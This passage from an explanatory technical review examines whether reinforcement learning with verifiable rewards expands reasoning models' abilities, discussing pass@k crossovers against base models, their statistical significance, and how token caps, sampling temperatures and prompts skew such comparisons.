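With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@5 is 78%.

The researchers compared models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Both models in a pair got the same prompt without worked examples, the same sampling settings and the same token limit. The starting models usually overtook the trained ones when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 450 steps on problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions:

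| Test | pass@1, before → after | pass@256, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training problems | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, test problems | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

On the 2024 AIME, another trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 problems at least once. The base model solved all of those and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$.

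A model given many attempts can solve some problems by lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked solutions to the hardest AIME problems by hand. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found sound reasoning for five of the six that the base model had solved. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

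Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and the AMC, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The judge was a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it may have been biased towards reasoning written in a familiar style. Wen and colleagues checked only a sample of its judgements by hand.

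### Are the crossovers real?

Many of the published crossovers are too small to distinguish from chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual token limits, only one model showed both a statistically significant gain at small $k$ and a statistically significant loss at large $k$, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models.

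Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. All four had started from distilled reasoning models.

| Model | Gain at $k=1$ (points) | Difference at $k=128$ (points) | Significant crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
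| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The losses came from a small minority of problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems like the second, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer, and supplying up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution usually didn't help. On average, the trained models did better on hard problems, so Yang's results contradict the idea that RLVR generally makes models worse at them, but confirm that it can make a few of them unsolvable.

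Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model in several ways and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. The version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

### Does longer or broader training add abilities?

Experiments with longer training have not settled whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) did so according to its developers, but ProRL-1.5B still had a crossover in Yang's test. *Ring-Zero* reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while first-try accuracy kept rising, and interprets this as a period of discovery followed by one of sharpening.

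*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Some of the gains could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The paper offers stronger evidence from another experiment, in which training only on questions where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

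Experiments with combined skills suggest a larger role for RLVR. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on the number game Countdown. The models then solved games with more numbers and built expressions with structures they hadn't seen in training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on three-part mathematics problems after reinforcement learning that included two-part ones, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helped models solve longer combined problems only when earlier fine-tuning had included some combined problems, not just the separate skills.

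These results suggest that RLVR can extend a way of combining skills to longer problems. There is much less evidence that it can produce new strategies, which Sun and colleagues almost never saw in OMEGA.

### Token caps

A token limit can hide the benefit of reasoning by cutting off longer answers, as happened with some of the puzzles discussed earlier. In Yang's programming tests with a 2,000-token limit, the starting model failed to finish 50% of its answers, and the two further-trained models failed to finish 61% to 82% of theirs. At that limit, both trained models scored below the starting model at every $k$ up to 64. With an 8,000-token limit, both had higher first-try accuracy than the starting model.

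A cap can also exaggerate the benefit if training has made a model more concise. DeepScaleR's starting model was already a wordy reasoning model, and on 1,000 mathematics problems it hit the limit far more often than DeepScaleR did:

| Token limit | Unfinished, starting model | Unfinished, DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR's first-try lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 |
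| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 |

More than half of the lead seen with an 8,000-token cap disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish their answers. In the pass@k comparison, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, one that could be due to chance at 16,000, and a statistically significant one at 32,000.

Researchers can avoid this problem by raising the limit until scores stop changing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which raising a cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 barely changed the answers and added only 2.9 tokens to their average length.

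### Sampling settings and prompts

Researchers often use different sampling settings for the two kinds of model. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), the instruction-tuned models ran at temperature zero and the reasoning models at their default settings. These settings may reflect normal use, but they could also account for part of any gap. The effect is larger for pass@k, where varied answers help.

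Using the same temperature for both models can also be unfair. Yue and colleagues found that the base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0 while the trained model was fairly stable, so a high setting would have favoured the trained model. They chose 0.6 because both did well there. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were about as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the crossover.

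Changing the prompt can shift the baseline score by as much as the gap. Munjal and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt raised the Qwen3-8B base model's score on clinical calculations from 52.1% to 72.4%, but lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model's score from 62.1% to 46.4%.

Asking a model to justify its answer can improve accuracy even when the justification comes after the answer. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, asked models to answer first and then justify the answer. This improved accuracy over ordinary direct answering in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, rose from 19.8% to 28.7%. The models had already answered when they wrote the justification, so the gain must have come from the changed instruction. A study that uses a weaker direct-answer prompt will overstate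 the benefit of reasoning.

### Choosing the comparison

Someone choosing a model to buy should fix a budget, in money or waiting time, and compare how well each model can do within it. A larger direct model may be the better choice, since Boizard and colleagues found that one can be cheaper at the same accuracy. The best choice can also depend on the task. On one part of *InfoOrgBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol used about five times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored only 3.2 points higher. On another, Sol used about four times as many and scored 27.1 points higher. The buyer may also need to divide the budget between questions, because models do this badly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), models given one token budget for a whole exam used too many tokens on the early questions and did not account for how many points each question was worth.

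To find out what a model can do, a researcher should give it the prompt and settings that work best for it and enough tokens to finish, even if these differ between models. The gap between models measured this way combines the effects of training and longer answers. Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain also combines them.

A comparison that isolates the effect of training needs the same problems, number of attempts and checker for both models, a length cap high enough that few answers reach it, and prompts and temperatures that suit both. For pass@k, adding problems is better than adding attempts per problem. Yang estimates that testing DeepScaleR on 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each would have an 88% chance of detecting its loss at large $k$, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each, which is the same total number of answers.
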